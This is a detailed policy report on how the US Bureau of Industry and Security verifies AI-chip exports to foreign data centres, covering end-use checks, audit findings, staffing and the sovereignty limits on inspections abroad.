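# On-site inspection of foreign data centres by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, and the sovereignty objections to it

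## What an end-use check is and why it now concerns data centres

The United States permits the sale abroad of many advanced computer chips on conditions about where they go, who receives them and how the buyer uses them. Once a chip has lawfully left the country, officials in Washington cannot tell whether the buyer keeps to those conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that writes and enforces controls on such exports, therefore carries out end-use checks. An end-use check is an inquiry into a foreign company that takes part in an export, usually with a visit to its premises. A pre-license check comes before BIS decides whether to grant a licence, and a post-shipment verification comes after delivery. According to the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that audits BIS, the checks help to ensure that buyers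 use American exports as intended and let BIS assess whether the buyers are legitimate.

This method works less well for AI chips because they are used in data centres, where one company often owns the machines and another, possibly in a different country, uses them. An official can count all the machines in the building without learning who is using them.

### How American law follows the goods

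BIS controls dual-use items, which have both commercial and military applications, though it says relatively few exports of them need a licence. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover whatever is "subject to the EAR", the phrase BIS uses to define its jurisdiction. This includes everything inside the United States and, in BIS's words, everything of US origin "wherever located". It also includes foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or are the direct product of specified American technology or software.

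The provisions on direct products matter a great deal for AI chips because Nvidia, the leading American designer, has most of its chips made in Taiwan. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), counts more than a dozen such provisions and notes that a seller can violate them with a product that never entered the United States.

An American item stays subject to the EAR however often it changes hands, according to BIS's guidance on reexports (2015). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the US government's phrase "the law follows the goods" and describes how long the chain of owners can be. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from one of the many small resellers that a few large distributors supply.

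An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains. Whether a deal needs one depends on the item's classification, destination country, end user and end use. The most advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and most computers that contain them as 4A090.

The regulations also distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, so the item doesn't have to move. A firm in Bangkok makes a transfer if it sells a server to the firm next door, or if it keeps the server but switches it from weather forecasting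 to missile design. That change of use may need its own licence.

Under a standard BIS condition reproduced by the Export Law Blog, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application and its accompanying letters. BIS relies on these statements when it grants the licence, and an end-use check tests them.

Many end-use requirements apply only to someone with "knowledge" of the restricted use. Some other requirements apply regardless of knowledge, such as those on shipments to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. BIS defines knowledge broadly to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and it can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore gains little by not asking questions. In July 2025 BIS reached a settlement with an exporter,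 alongside a criminal guilty plea, over violations that rested on this broader sense of knowledge. The penalty was $140 million, and according to Morgan Lewis the settlement was the first of its kind.

But the standard has a limit, which is why BIS wants to make its own inspections. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had knowledge of a planned diversion, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. The foreign reseller is liable under the EAR, but to trace the chips further, BIS would need that company's records and perhaps a visit.

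These rules are all American law, and BIS itself notes that complying with the EAR relieves nobody of duties under foreign law. The sovereignty dispute arises because a claim to regulate a server abroad does not by itself give American officials a right to enter the building that houses it.

### One shipment, three things to verify

Suppose an American manufacturer applies to send 1,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a Malaysian company with a data centre near Johor Bahru. The company declares that it will rent computing power to banks and universities in the region. BIS has to verify the destination, end user and end use, and any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

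To check the destination, inspectors establish whether the servers are in the declared building. If the company has sent them on to Shenzhen without a licence, it has broken the rules on reexport. Such diversion happens on a large scale. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Members of the network allegedly declared customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, and relabelled the goods as "adapters", according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Shipping papers and serial numbers are the obvious evidence of where the servers went, and inspectors can check both during a visit.

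To check the end user, BIS tries to find out whether the Malaysian company is a real business, whether it holds the servers itself, and who owns it. The EAR calls what officials are trying to establish "bona fides", which the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, explains as legitimacy and reliability relating to the end use and end user. BIS may add a company to its Unverified List if it cannot verify the company's bona fides. A pre-license check deals mainly with these questions about the end user, because there are no servers to count yet.

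A case from August 2025 shows what officials look for. US prosecutors charged two people with sending AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors alleged that the pair's company, ALX Solutions, had listed freight forwarders as the final recipients and sold to firms with no apparent history of using such chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the company had also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

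The third thing to check is the end use, meaning what the servers actually do. Fraud detection for a bank would match the declaration, but work for a foreign military intelligence service would not, even if the servers and the company were the ones in the application. End use is the hardest of the three to verify because a chip looks the same whatever job it runs. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective for confirming where chips are. For confirming end use, they rate comparing the customer's declaration with its known line of business as low, and auditing how much computing power a provider has given each customer as medium.

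### What stands in a data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the electricity and cooling to run them. In one built for AI, the chips do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run a model. Servers commonly hold eight chips each and sit in tall metal racks. Fast network links join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model together. The servers have serial numbers, and the operator normally keeps an inventory of which server is in which rack.

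A data centre's power supply gives a rough check on whether a declared shipment is plausible. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about ten kilowatts, so the 1,000 servers in the example would need about ten megawatts, not counting cooling. In May 2025 guidance, summarised by Morgan Lewis, BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centres of ten megawatts or more. BIS also told exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space for the chips on order.

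In a data centre, a scheduler assigns each job to a group of free machines, while other programs handle customer accounts and monitor temperature, power, faults and network traffic. An operator can often use the logs from these programs to work out which account used which machines, when and how heavily. Working out the purpose of a job from the logs is much harder, especially if the customer rents whole machines and installs its own software.

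The operator is the company that runs the data centre. A tenant rents computing power in it, often from another country, under an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. One company may own the building and another the servers, and a tenant may resell part of its share to other customers. A single name in the "end user" box of a licence application can therefore cover several companies.

### Moving a chip and renting its computing power

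Most goods can be used only by someone who has them. A factory must have an American machine tool to work with it, so an official who finds the tool on the declared factory floor learns a good deal about who uses it and for what. Chips in a data centre, however, can be rented and used from another country. A company in Shanghai can open an account with the operator near Johor Bahru, send over its data and programs, train a model on 8,000 chips for a month and download the result. The servers stay where they are, so customs has no shipment to China to record. An inspector who came during that month would find every server in its rack, with the right serial number and in working order.

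American controls on AI chips began with the hardware. BIS introduced them on 7 October 2022, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Since 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, even if the company receiving the chips is somewhere else. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing to the whole world, but BIS never enforced it. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.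 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally withdrew the worldwide framework, brought in licences for five more countries, Malaysia among them, and added a control on data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. (It uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier documents have AI.)

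Before that last step, the rules had a gap. From late 2023, a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia needed a licence for its chips, but the headquarters test did not cover a Malaysian-owned one with a Chinese tenant. BIS (2025) tried to narrow the gap in a policy statement that May. It reasoned that an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end use or end user, can occur when a provider lets a Chinese company train AI models on chips the provider already holds, even if the chips don't move. But the statement applied only where there was knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a provider whose tenant looked like an ordinary technology company might well have lacked that knowledge.

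It is open to argument how far existing law already covered rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would write remote access expressly into the export control statute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable" several of the November rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. BIS's motive is easier to establish. In its press release, BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), described the practice as a loophole that Chinese firms had used.

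In an end-use check, inspectors may find that a diverted server has left an empty slot in a rack and perhaps some shipping papers, but the evidence of a rented server is a contract, payments, a customer account and entries in the operating logs. These rental records are privately held and may expose the business of tenants unrelated to the inquiry. Emptying a hall of 1,000 servers also takes trucks and probably days, whereas an operator can give the same hall to a new tenant within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

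A Chinese name on the customer list does not prove a violation. Morgan Lewis observed in February 2026 that the United States had no general embargo on Chinese access to data centres, and the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. To judge a rental, officials have to find out who ultimately owns the tenant, how much computing power it rents and what kind of work it does with it. They depend on the operator's records for most of this information.

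## How a check is carried out, from selection to rating

Two groups of BIS staff share the work of an end-use check. Export compliance specialists search trade records, choose what to check and keep the files. Export control officers, the BIS officials posted abroad, make most of the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (OIG), which published two audits of this work in 2026, divides a check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Only the inspection happens at the foreign company's premises.

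Pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications follow the same steps but have different deadlines. BIS guidance allows 14 days from the request to the visit for a pre-license check, while the exporter waits for an answer, and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. Both figures come from *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

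BIS can also verify a shipment that never needed a licence, according to BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. It can therefore still check servers that a Malaysian-owned company bought before November 2026, when BIS extended licensing to Malaysia.

### Selecting a transaction

Every year BIS issues a targeting strategy to guide specialists, with priority given to high-risk dual-use goods, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. The specialists search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. Other BIS offices sometimes send them the names of companies that have appeared in intelligence. A supervisor approves the selection.

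The specialist then tries to get the exporter's paperwork, including the licence with its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading, the invoice or purchase order and, if possible, pictures or technical specifications of the goods. An officer can use these papers to compare what the exporter declared with what is in the building. However, BIS does not require specialists to obtain them, and an officer may set out without all of them.

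According to GAO, BIS may check any party to the transaction, not only the final user of the goods. That party could be the purchaser or a company that handles the goods on the way. A check on a freight forwarder might confirm that it passes goods on properly without confirming where they ended up. The same problem can arise in a data centre if BIS checks the operator but not its tenants.

### Who makes the visit

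Export control officers are BIS special agents with law enforcement experience who also hold limited appointments in the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service. BIS's programme page lists eleven positions: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. BIS also has an analyst in Ottawa. Each officer covers a region. BIS lists Malaysia under its Singapore office, so the officer there would probably carry out any check on the data centre near Johor Bahru in the earlier example.

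The number has since grown. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary on BIS's fiscal 2027 budget request, gives a baseline of 25 officers abroad before further expansion. Some of those posts may still be vacant because BIS only recently received money for more officers.

Where no officer is available, BIS can send a team of special agents from the United States for about two weeks under its Sentinel Program. The agents know export law and have investigated crimes, but usually don't know the country. They have to arrange their visits weeks ahead, which generally rules out pre-license checks with a 14-day deadline. BIS officials told GAO that the trips generally take place between May and September, and only if the agency has received its annual appropriation and set aside enough money.

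The remaining option is to ask staff at the American embassy to do the check. These are usually commercial officers from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, or diplomats from the State Department. BIS had no formal agreement with either agency on these checks and asked for each one as a "favor". GAO saw a conflict of interest in using the commercial officers, because an officer might introduce an American manufacturer to a local distributor and later have to judge whether that distributor was trustworthy. GAO also found that foreign nationals employed by the International Trade Administration had carried out at least two checks on their own, against BIS policy.

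Export control officers made about 55 percent of the checks on firearms and related goods in fiscal 2021 to 2023, Sentinel teams 38 percent and embassy staff 7 percent. For goods in general, officers made about 64 percent of the checks in fiscal 2022, with another 14 percent by officers on temporary postings, and about 88 percent in fiscal 2025.

BIS gave new officers no training specific to the post, and the four whom GAO interviewed had not overlapped with their predecessors. BIS's written procedure and its handbook for officers dated from 2016, six years before the first controls on AI chips, and BIS officials agreed that both documents needed updating. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations on training and on agreements with other agencies.

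### Arranging and making the visit

A specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both that BIS plans a check. The officer or visiting team then schedules it with the American embassy and the host government. Rules for checks differ between countries and can be complex, which is one reason BIS prefers resident officers. American law provides for these visits, but in practice an officer needs the company's cooperation to get inside.

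The company usually knows that an inspection is coming. If it has sold its servers, notice gives it some time to invent an explanation or find replacements, although replacing 1,000 servers would be difficult. Notice is more useful to an operator with an undeclared tenant, because the tenant can stop work for the day.

In a pre-license check, the officer asks whether the company exists at the stated address, what it does and whether it has a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, the officer asks to see the goods, compares them with the shipping papers and asks how the company uses them. If the licence set conditions, the officer also checks whether the company has met them. Officers may bring back photographs, emails and copies of documents.

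Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. BIS's procedure calls for a brief description of the premises, what the officer did there and what information they obtained. One officer told GAO that everybody had their own format for this report.

### Ratings and their consequences

BIS uses three ratings. *Favourable* means that the company complies with the licence and the regulations or, in a pre-license check, that it appears to be a reliable recipient. *Unfavourable* means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to another place or user. *Unverified* means that the officer could not complete the check. The company may have refused to cooperate, or the officer may have been unable to find it, enter the premises or establish what had happened to the goods. An unverified rating does not show that the company did anything wrong, because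 the government may have obstructed the check.

The specialist enters the result and the recommended rating in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favourable rating ends the matter. After an unfavourable rating, the specialist must open an investigative lead, which BIS agents use to decide whether to start a criminal or administrative case. The specialist must also add the parties to an internal Watch List, which brings extra scrutiny to their later licence applications. An unverified rating also puts a company on the Watch List, and the specialist may nominate the company for the public Unverified List. BIS can go further and refuse or revoke licences, or place the company on the Entity List. A quarter of all checks in fiscal 2022 led to some follow-up action, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

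The timing of the check limits what these measures can achieve. If a pre-license check goes badly, BIS can refuse the licence and the chips stay where they are. By the time of a post-shipment verification, the chips are already abroad. BIS can then penalise the company and cut off later deliveries, but these steps do not return the servers or stop them running.

### How many checks BIS makes

The number of checks has nearly doubled since fiscal 2020. US fiscal years end on 30 September. The newest figures, for fiscal 2025, come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for that year, and those for 2024 come from BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025).

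| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Countries | Pre-license checks | Post-shipment verifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 987 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 1,030 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,151 | 54 | 84 | 1,067 |
| 2024 | over 1,440 | 60 | – | – |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | 54 | 1,786 |

*Export Enforcement Actions See Record Penalties, Tougher Policies*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports more than 1,500 checks in 2023, a record at the time.

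All of the growth in checks between 2022 and 2025 came from post-shipment verifications. Pre-license checks fell from 7 percent of the total to 3 percent. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made a pre-license check for roughly one application in 560. For the rest, it relied on documents, intelligence and what it already knew about the buyer.

The totals cover all kinds of goods, from firearms to semiconductors, and BIS's 2025 report gives no separate figure for data centres. Under a 1998 defence act, BIS does report separately on post-shipment verifications of high-performance computers in 48 countries and territories, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In fiscal 2022 it carried out none of these verifications because it had issued no licences for those computers.

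### The May 2026 audit: checks against diversion to Russia and Belarus

The first of the OIG's 2026 audits, published in May, covered fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS was trying to stop American goods from reaching Russia and Belarus through other countries. BIS's case system held 2,988 checks for those two years, of which 676 mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS had rated 544 of these favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

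Auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks. They took all 132 rated unfavourable or unverified and added 25 favourable ones that they picked themselves. Since most of the sample is difficult cases, its error rates may not apply to the other checks.

The auditors also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks. Most did not mention using the annual targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. They had to search millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They did this largely by hand, with spreadsheets, because the case system could not combine data from different sources or flag suspicious transactions.

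Record-keeping was also poor. Supporting documents were missing from the case system for 111 of the 157 checks. When auditors asked, specialists produced additional documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find no documents, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating from a summary, without the photographs, emails or shipping papers that the officer had collected.

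Some bad ratings had no consequences. Specialists failed to open a lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a prompt entry on the Watch List and 15 led to no entry; the longest delay was 706 days. In one case, the supposed final recipient in Hong Kong had not answered BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

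The OIG had reported similar faults in a March 2020 audit. It found that specialists selected transactions by different methods, that some records were inaccurate or did not match the targeting criteria, and that checks stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures and produced guides, but auditors who read them for the 2026 report found only instructions for entering data.

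This time the OIG made six recommendations. BIS accepted four: to write down a method for selecting and documenting checks, to train staff in it, to target shipments systematically, and to make supervisors confirm follow-up. It declined to study the cost of automated tools because it was already developing them, and the OIG treated that recommendation as met. BIS also declined to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that the number depends on the administration's priorities and the access officers can get, and that a fixed target would encourage hurried inspections. The OIG asked it to reconsider, pointing out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

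BIS also objected, fairly, to the auditors' statement that it checked less than 1 percent of exported items. It replied that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. BIS argued less convincingly that the checks had proved effective because almost 20 percent of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had ended in a rating other than favourable. But in 94 of those 132 cases, the officer had been unable to complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in the other 38, or about 6 percent of all checks aimed at the two countries. The auditors also noted that BIS has no real means of measuring how much its checks improve compliance.

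### The June 2026 audit: China and Hong Kong

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), followed in June and covered only post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 verifications in that period, while American companies made about 9.3 million exports there, or roughly 14,600 for each verification. Verifications as a share of exports ranged from 0.003 percent in 2022 to 0.0125 percent in 2023. As in the May audit, the comparison includes many exports that BIS would have no reason to inspect.

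The auditors were mainly concerned with what happened after BIS decided to make a check. They found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in the case system, some of them years later. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these cases. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million. The published report does not describe them because BIS had those details removed.

The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines for closing a file. A specialist has ten days to submit a favourable result to a supervisor and five days to submit a bad one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the unfinished paperwork, specialists had not opened investigative leads in five cases or put Chinese companies with bad results on the Watch List in 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS's case system cannot send reminders, so a supervisor has to look at each file to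 see whether it is overdue.

The OIG recommended that supervisors track each verification from approval to closure and report open cases and completed follow-up to the Assistant Secretary in charge of enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but rejected the overall finding that it "has not taken adequate action" on China. It said end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The OIG agreed, but called them BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted exported items and are using them as intended.

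### What the audits imply for data centres

Neither audit examined data centres specifically, but some of the faults would matter more there than elsewhere, most clearly those in selection. Specialists look for suspicious transactions mainly in shipping and licence records, which do not show who rents computing power. Even a much better search of those records would miss a Malaysian operator that takes on a Chinese customer two years after its last delivery. BIS would need to learn of the customer from intelligence, an informant or the operator's own reports.

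Delay is also a greater problem when checking a rental than when checking a server's location, because a server in the wrong place will often still be there two months later. The tenant in the earlier example needed 8,000 chips for only one month, half the 60 days BIS allows for a visit. In GAO's study of firearms, BIS took an average of 91 days from opening a post-shipment verification to closing it, and 159 days for a pre-license check. GAO could not tell whether the delay came before or after the visit, because the case system did not record the date of the visit. An officer who arrives after the tenant has left can reconstruct the rental only if the operator has kept its logs and is willing to show them.

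Rental records are harder to read than shipping papers, and the May audit found that BIS often failed to put even the simpler documents into its case system. It also found that some specialists kept customers' emails, invoices and contracts outside the system. A supervisor who sees only a trip report cannot judge whether the officer read the logs correctly. A host government can also reasonably ask who will hold its companies' records once they leave the country.

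The tiny percentages in the audits are less worrying. Export statistics may count a large delivery of AI servers as a single shipment, the same as a box of valves, yet an officer can see 1,000 servers in one visit. BIS could therefore check a far larger share of exported AI chips than of exports in general if it gave them priority. It would still need specialists to choose the right buildings and make sure the visits took place.

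### Money and staff for 2026 and 2027

BIS says it has too few people abroad. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS also lacked the money for enough end-use checks, including in countries through which companies had sent semiconductors to Russia. In October 2024, no export control officer was responsible for most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere.

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024. For 2026, BIS requested $303 million, with 193 more special agents in the United States and 18 more officers abroad. It said it had 12 staff overseas, including the one in Ottawa, and called this "far too few". Congress approved $235 million, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The OIG noted in May 2026 that Congress had recently provided money specifically for hiring export control officers.

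BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The request would add 290 special agents and 40 officers abroad, bringing the number of officers abroad to more than 65. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published the text of an amendment that would have BIS station officers to cover every region of the world.

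More officers would shorten the wait for a visit and leave less work to embassy staff, but they would not fix the problems that auditors found in selecting transactions, keeping records and following up bad results, because specialists and supervisors do that work. The 2027 request does include 57 analysts for the office that runs the checks, as Mondaq reports, and BIS plans to replace its case system. Keeping experienced people may be as hard as hiring. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put turnover at BIS at nearly 20 percent.

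The request also includes 38 specialised engineers. BIS wants them as expert witnesses in criminal cases, though they could in principle help an officer interpret a data centre's logs.

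## What entitles American officials to enter a foreign data centre

The officers and engineers BIS sends abroad have no legal power to enter a foreign building, however many of them Congress pays for. To get into the data centre near Johor Bahru, an officer needs the agreement of the company that runs it and, in practice, at least the tolerance of the Malaysian government. BIS tries to secure that agreement in advance, mainly by making it a condition of receiving the chips.

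### What American law authorises

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarises the agency's main powers under the Act. BIS may regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It may list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and restrict supplies to them. It may take any other action necessary to carry out the Act that is "not otherwise prohibited by law".

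Section 1761, the Act's enforcement section, allows officials to demand records, issue subpoenas, investigate in the United States and abroad, and make pre-license and post-shipment inspections. An export control officer who visits Johor Bahru therefore acts within American law. But Congress cannot give that officer a right of entry in Malaysia, because international law allows Malaysia to insist that foreign officials investigate on its territory only with its consent.

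If a company refuses an inspection inside the United States, BIS can subpoena its records, and BIS agents can search the premises with a warrant. Neither a subpoena nor a warrant entitles those agents to enter a data centre in Johor Bahru. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, but a criminal case requires the Department of Justice to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. They conclude that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

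Avellar and Grunewald cite section 758.7 of the EAR as BIS's authority to review export documents. That section covers the clearing of shipments and allows officials to inspect goods on their way out of the country, examine invoices and packing lists, question people and stop a shipment from leaving. These powers are of little use once the servers are abroad. They may not help beforehand either, since a server built in Taiwan can reach Malaysia without passing through an American port.

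### Consent from the government and from the operator

To inspect a data centre in Malaysia, American officials need the Malaysian government's consent to make inquiries on its territory and the operator's consent to enter the building. If only the government agrees, the operator may still turn the officials away, unless Malaysian law or the operator's own promises require it to cooperate. If only the operator agrees, the officials can see the servers, but the government may object afterwards. A blocking law, which forbids companies to help foreign investigators without permission, may also prevent the operator from handing over records.

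A host government can agree to a single visit or to a standing arrangement for many. The United States can also negotiate terms for advanced chips with a whole country, as it did with the United Arab Emirates in 2025. The scope of an inspection depends on what the two governments agree. A host may let officers count servers but forbid them to copy customer records, or it may insist that its own officials attend.

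An operator's voluntary cooperation can go further than any of this, because the operator may show an officer everything that its contracts and local law allow. It cooperates mainly because it wants the next delivery. But it can stop cooperating at any moment, or choose which halls and screens the officer sees. An operator with an undeclared Chinese tenant, for example, might willingly show the racks but withhold the logs.

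If the building and the servers have different owners, a BIS officer needs cooperation from both. The landlord can admit the officer to the data hall, but the logs belong to the owner of the servers.

### Records that a foreign company must keep

Part 762 of the EAR, which can apply outside the United States, generally requires companies to keep documents on a controlled transaction for five years, including contracts, correspondence, invoices and financial records. Under section 762.7, a foreign company that has to keep such records must also produce them for inspection and copying when an authorised American official asks. If the company refuses, BIS can penalise it but, as with entry, cannot enforce the request by taking the records itself.

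These records also leave out much of what an inspector would want to see in a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the list of required records in section 762.2(a) does not include inventory logs. An operator may therefore have to keep the invoice for 1,000 servers but not a list of the racks that hold them. Records of which account ran which job are even less like export paperwork.

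It was doubtful whether the duty applied to rentals at all. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. An operator could reasonably have thought that a rental contract was outside BIS's authority. Wiley says the rule of November 2026 narrows that exemption considerably but does not remove it.

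The new rule should at least lead data centres to keep more documents. BIS now expects them to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. An operator that does this properly will have a file on each large tenant. An inspector could learn from the file who the tenant said it was, but not what the tenant did with the machines.

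### End-user statements and licence conditions

Buyers often sign a statement for the exporter or for BIS naming the end use and promising not to resell the goods without permission. An officer can check the buyer's conduct against this statement, but an ordinary one does not necessarily commit the buyer to admit inspectors. Before companies on the Unverified List can receive goods that need no licence, however, they must promise in writing to cooperate with end-use checks and to supply export records on request.

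For many licensed exports to China, the EAR also require an end-user statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. The statement shows that the Chinese government knows about the purchase, but it does not settle the terms of a visit, which Washington and Beijing dealt with in a separate understanding in 2004.

A licence gives BIS more leverage than a statement, because BIS can set conditions before export and the operator accepts them to get the chips. BIS could require the operator to admit officials, keep an inventory by serial number and retain logs for particular tenants. If an American exporter holds the licence, it must pass the conditions on in writing to the companies bound by them. The Export Control Reform Act keeps most licensing information confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many data centre licences contain such terms.

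BIS can also write conditions that avoid the need for a foreign visit. Its January 2026 Federal Register rule on Nvidia's H200 chips for China makes case-by-case review depend partly on independent testing of the chips in the United States, which does not require China's consent. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese recipient has demonstrated "sufficient security procedures", but BIS could confirm those in person only if China allowed an inspection.

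The November 2026 rule's new licence requirements could subject many more data centres to such conditions. For rentals to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The Shanghai company in the earlier example, with its 8,000 chips, would far exceed it.

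Under the control on rentals, an operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after the chips have arrived may itself have to apply for the licence. BIS can then negotiate access directly with the operator, which holds the logs. BIS gave operators that already had such tenants from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to keep those tenants.

Many data centres will still have no licence conditions to meet. A Malaysian operator that bought its servers before November 2026, and has no large tenant from a D:5 country or Macau, may never have needed a licence. BIS depends on voluntary cooperation to inspect those servers, unless the operator wants more chips. In Malaysia and the other four countries newly subject to licensing, the rule also exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent, if the exporter reports on them. BIS can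 instead subpoena the parent in the United States, though local law may limit what the parent can obtain from its subsidiary.

### The data-centre programme of October 2024

BIS made its most detailed attempt to obtain access in advance through the Validated End-User programme, which lets foreign companies approved by BIS receive certain goods without a licence for each shipment. The programme originally covered only China and India, and the oldest entries on its list date from October 2007. On 2 October 2024 BIS added a version for data centres (Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

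The new form was open to data centres in any country where advanced AI chips required a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. Eligible countries then included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia but not Malaysia, whose companies could generally buy the chips without a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, BIS acknowledged that data centres would face more barriers to entry than companies in the general programme. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, promised to "rigorously vet applicants".

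An applicant had to give the address of every site where it would use the chips and describe its ownership and its ties to governments, armed forces and companies on the Entity List. It also had to supply:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it;
- a plan for logging and monitoring;
- an account of how much computing power each end use required;
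- the procedures for controlling tenants' identities and access, if it ran a cloud service;
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting and reporting incidents.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS asked for a plan to keep out "prohibited technology". The regulation itself was stricter and required a plan to exclude all Chinese-origin equipment and Chinese vendors from the supply chain. An existing data centre with Chinese network switches might have had to replace them before it could qualify.

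Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State assessed each application together. If they approved it, BIS would send the company a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions. According to the Federal Register text, the conditions could include a ban on supplying computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". BIS was therefore prepared to limit remote access for validated data centres two years before it did so for data centres in general.

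BIS said it would consider whether the host country had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. A company that wanted to join had to get its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments. This involved the host government before the chips arrived, but the obligation was loosely drafted. It appears in BIS's introduction and not in section 748.15, the regulation that governs the programme, which refers only to the country's export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes. BIS also did not require governments to promise to admit American inspectors, so a government could give assurances about a data centre and still object to a visit.

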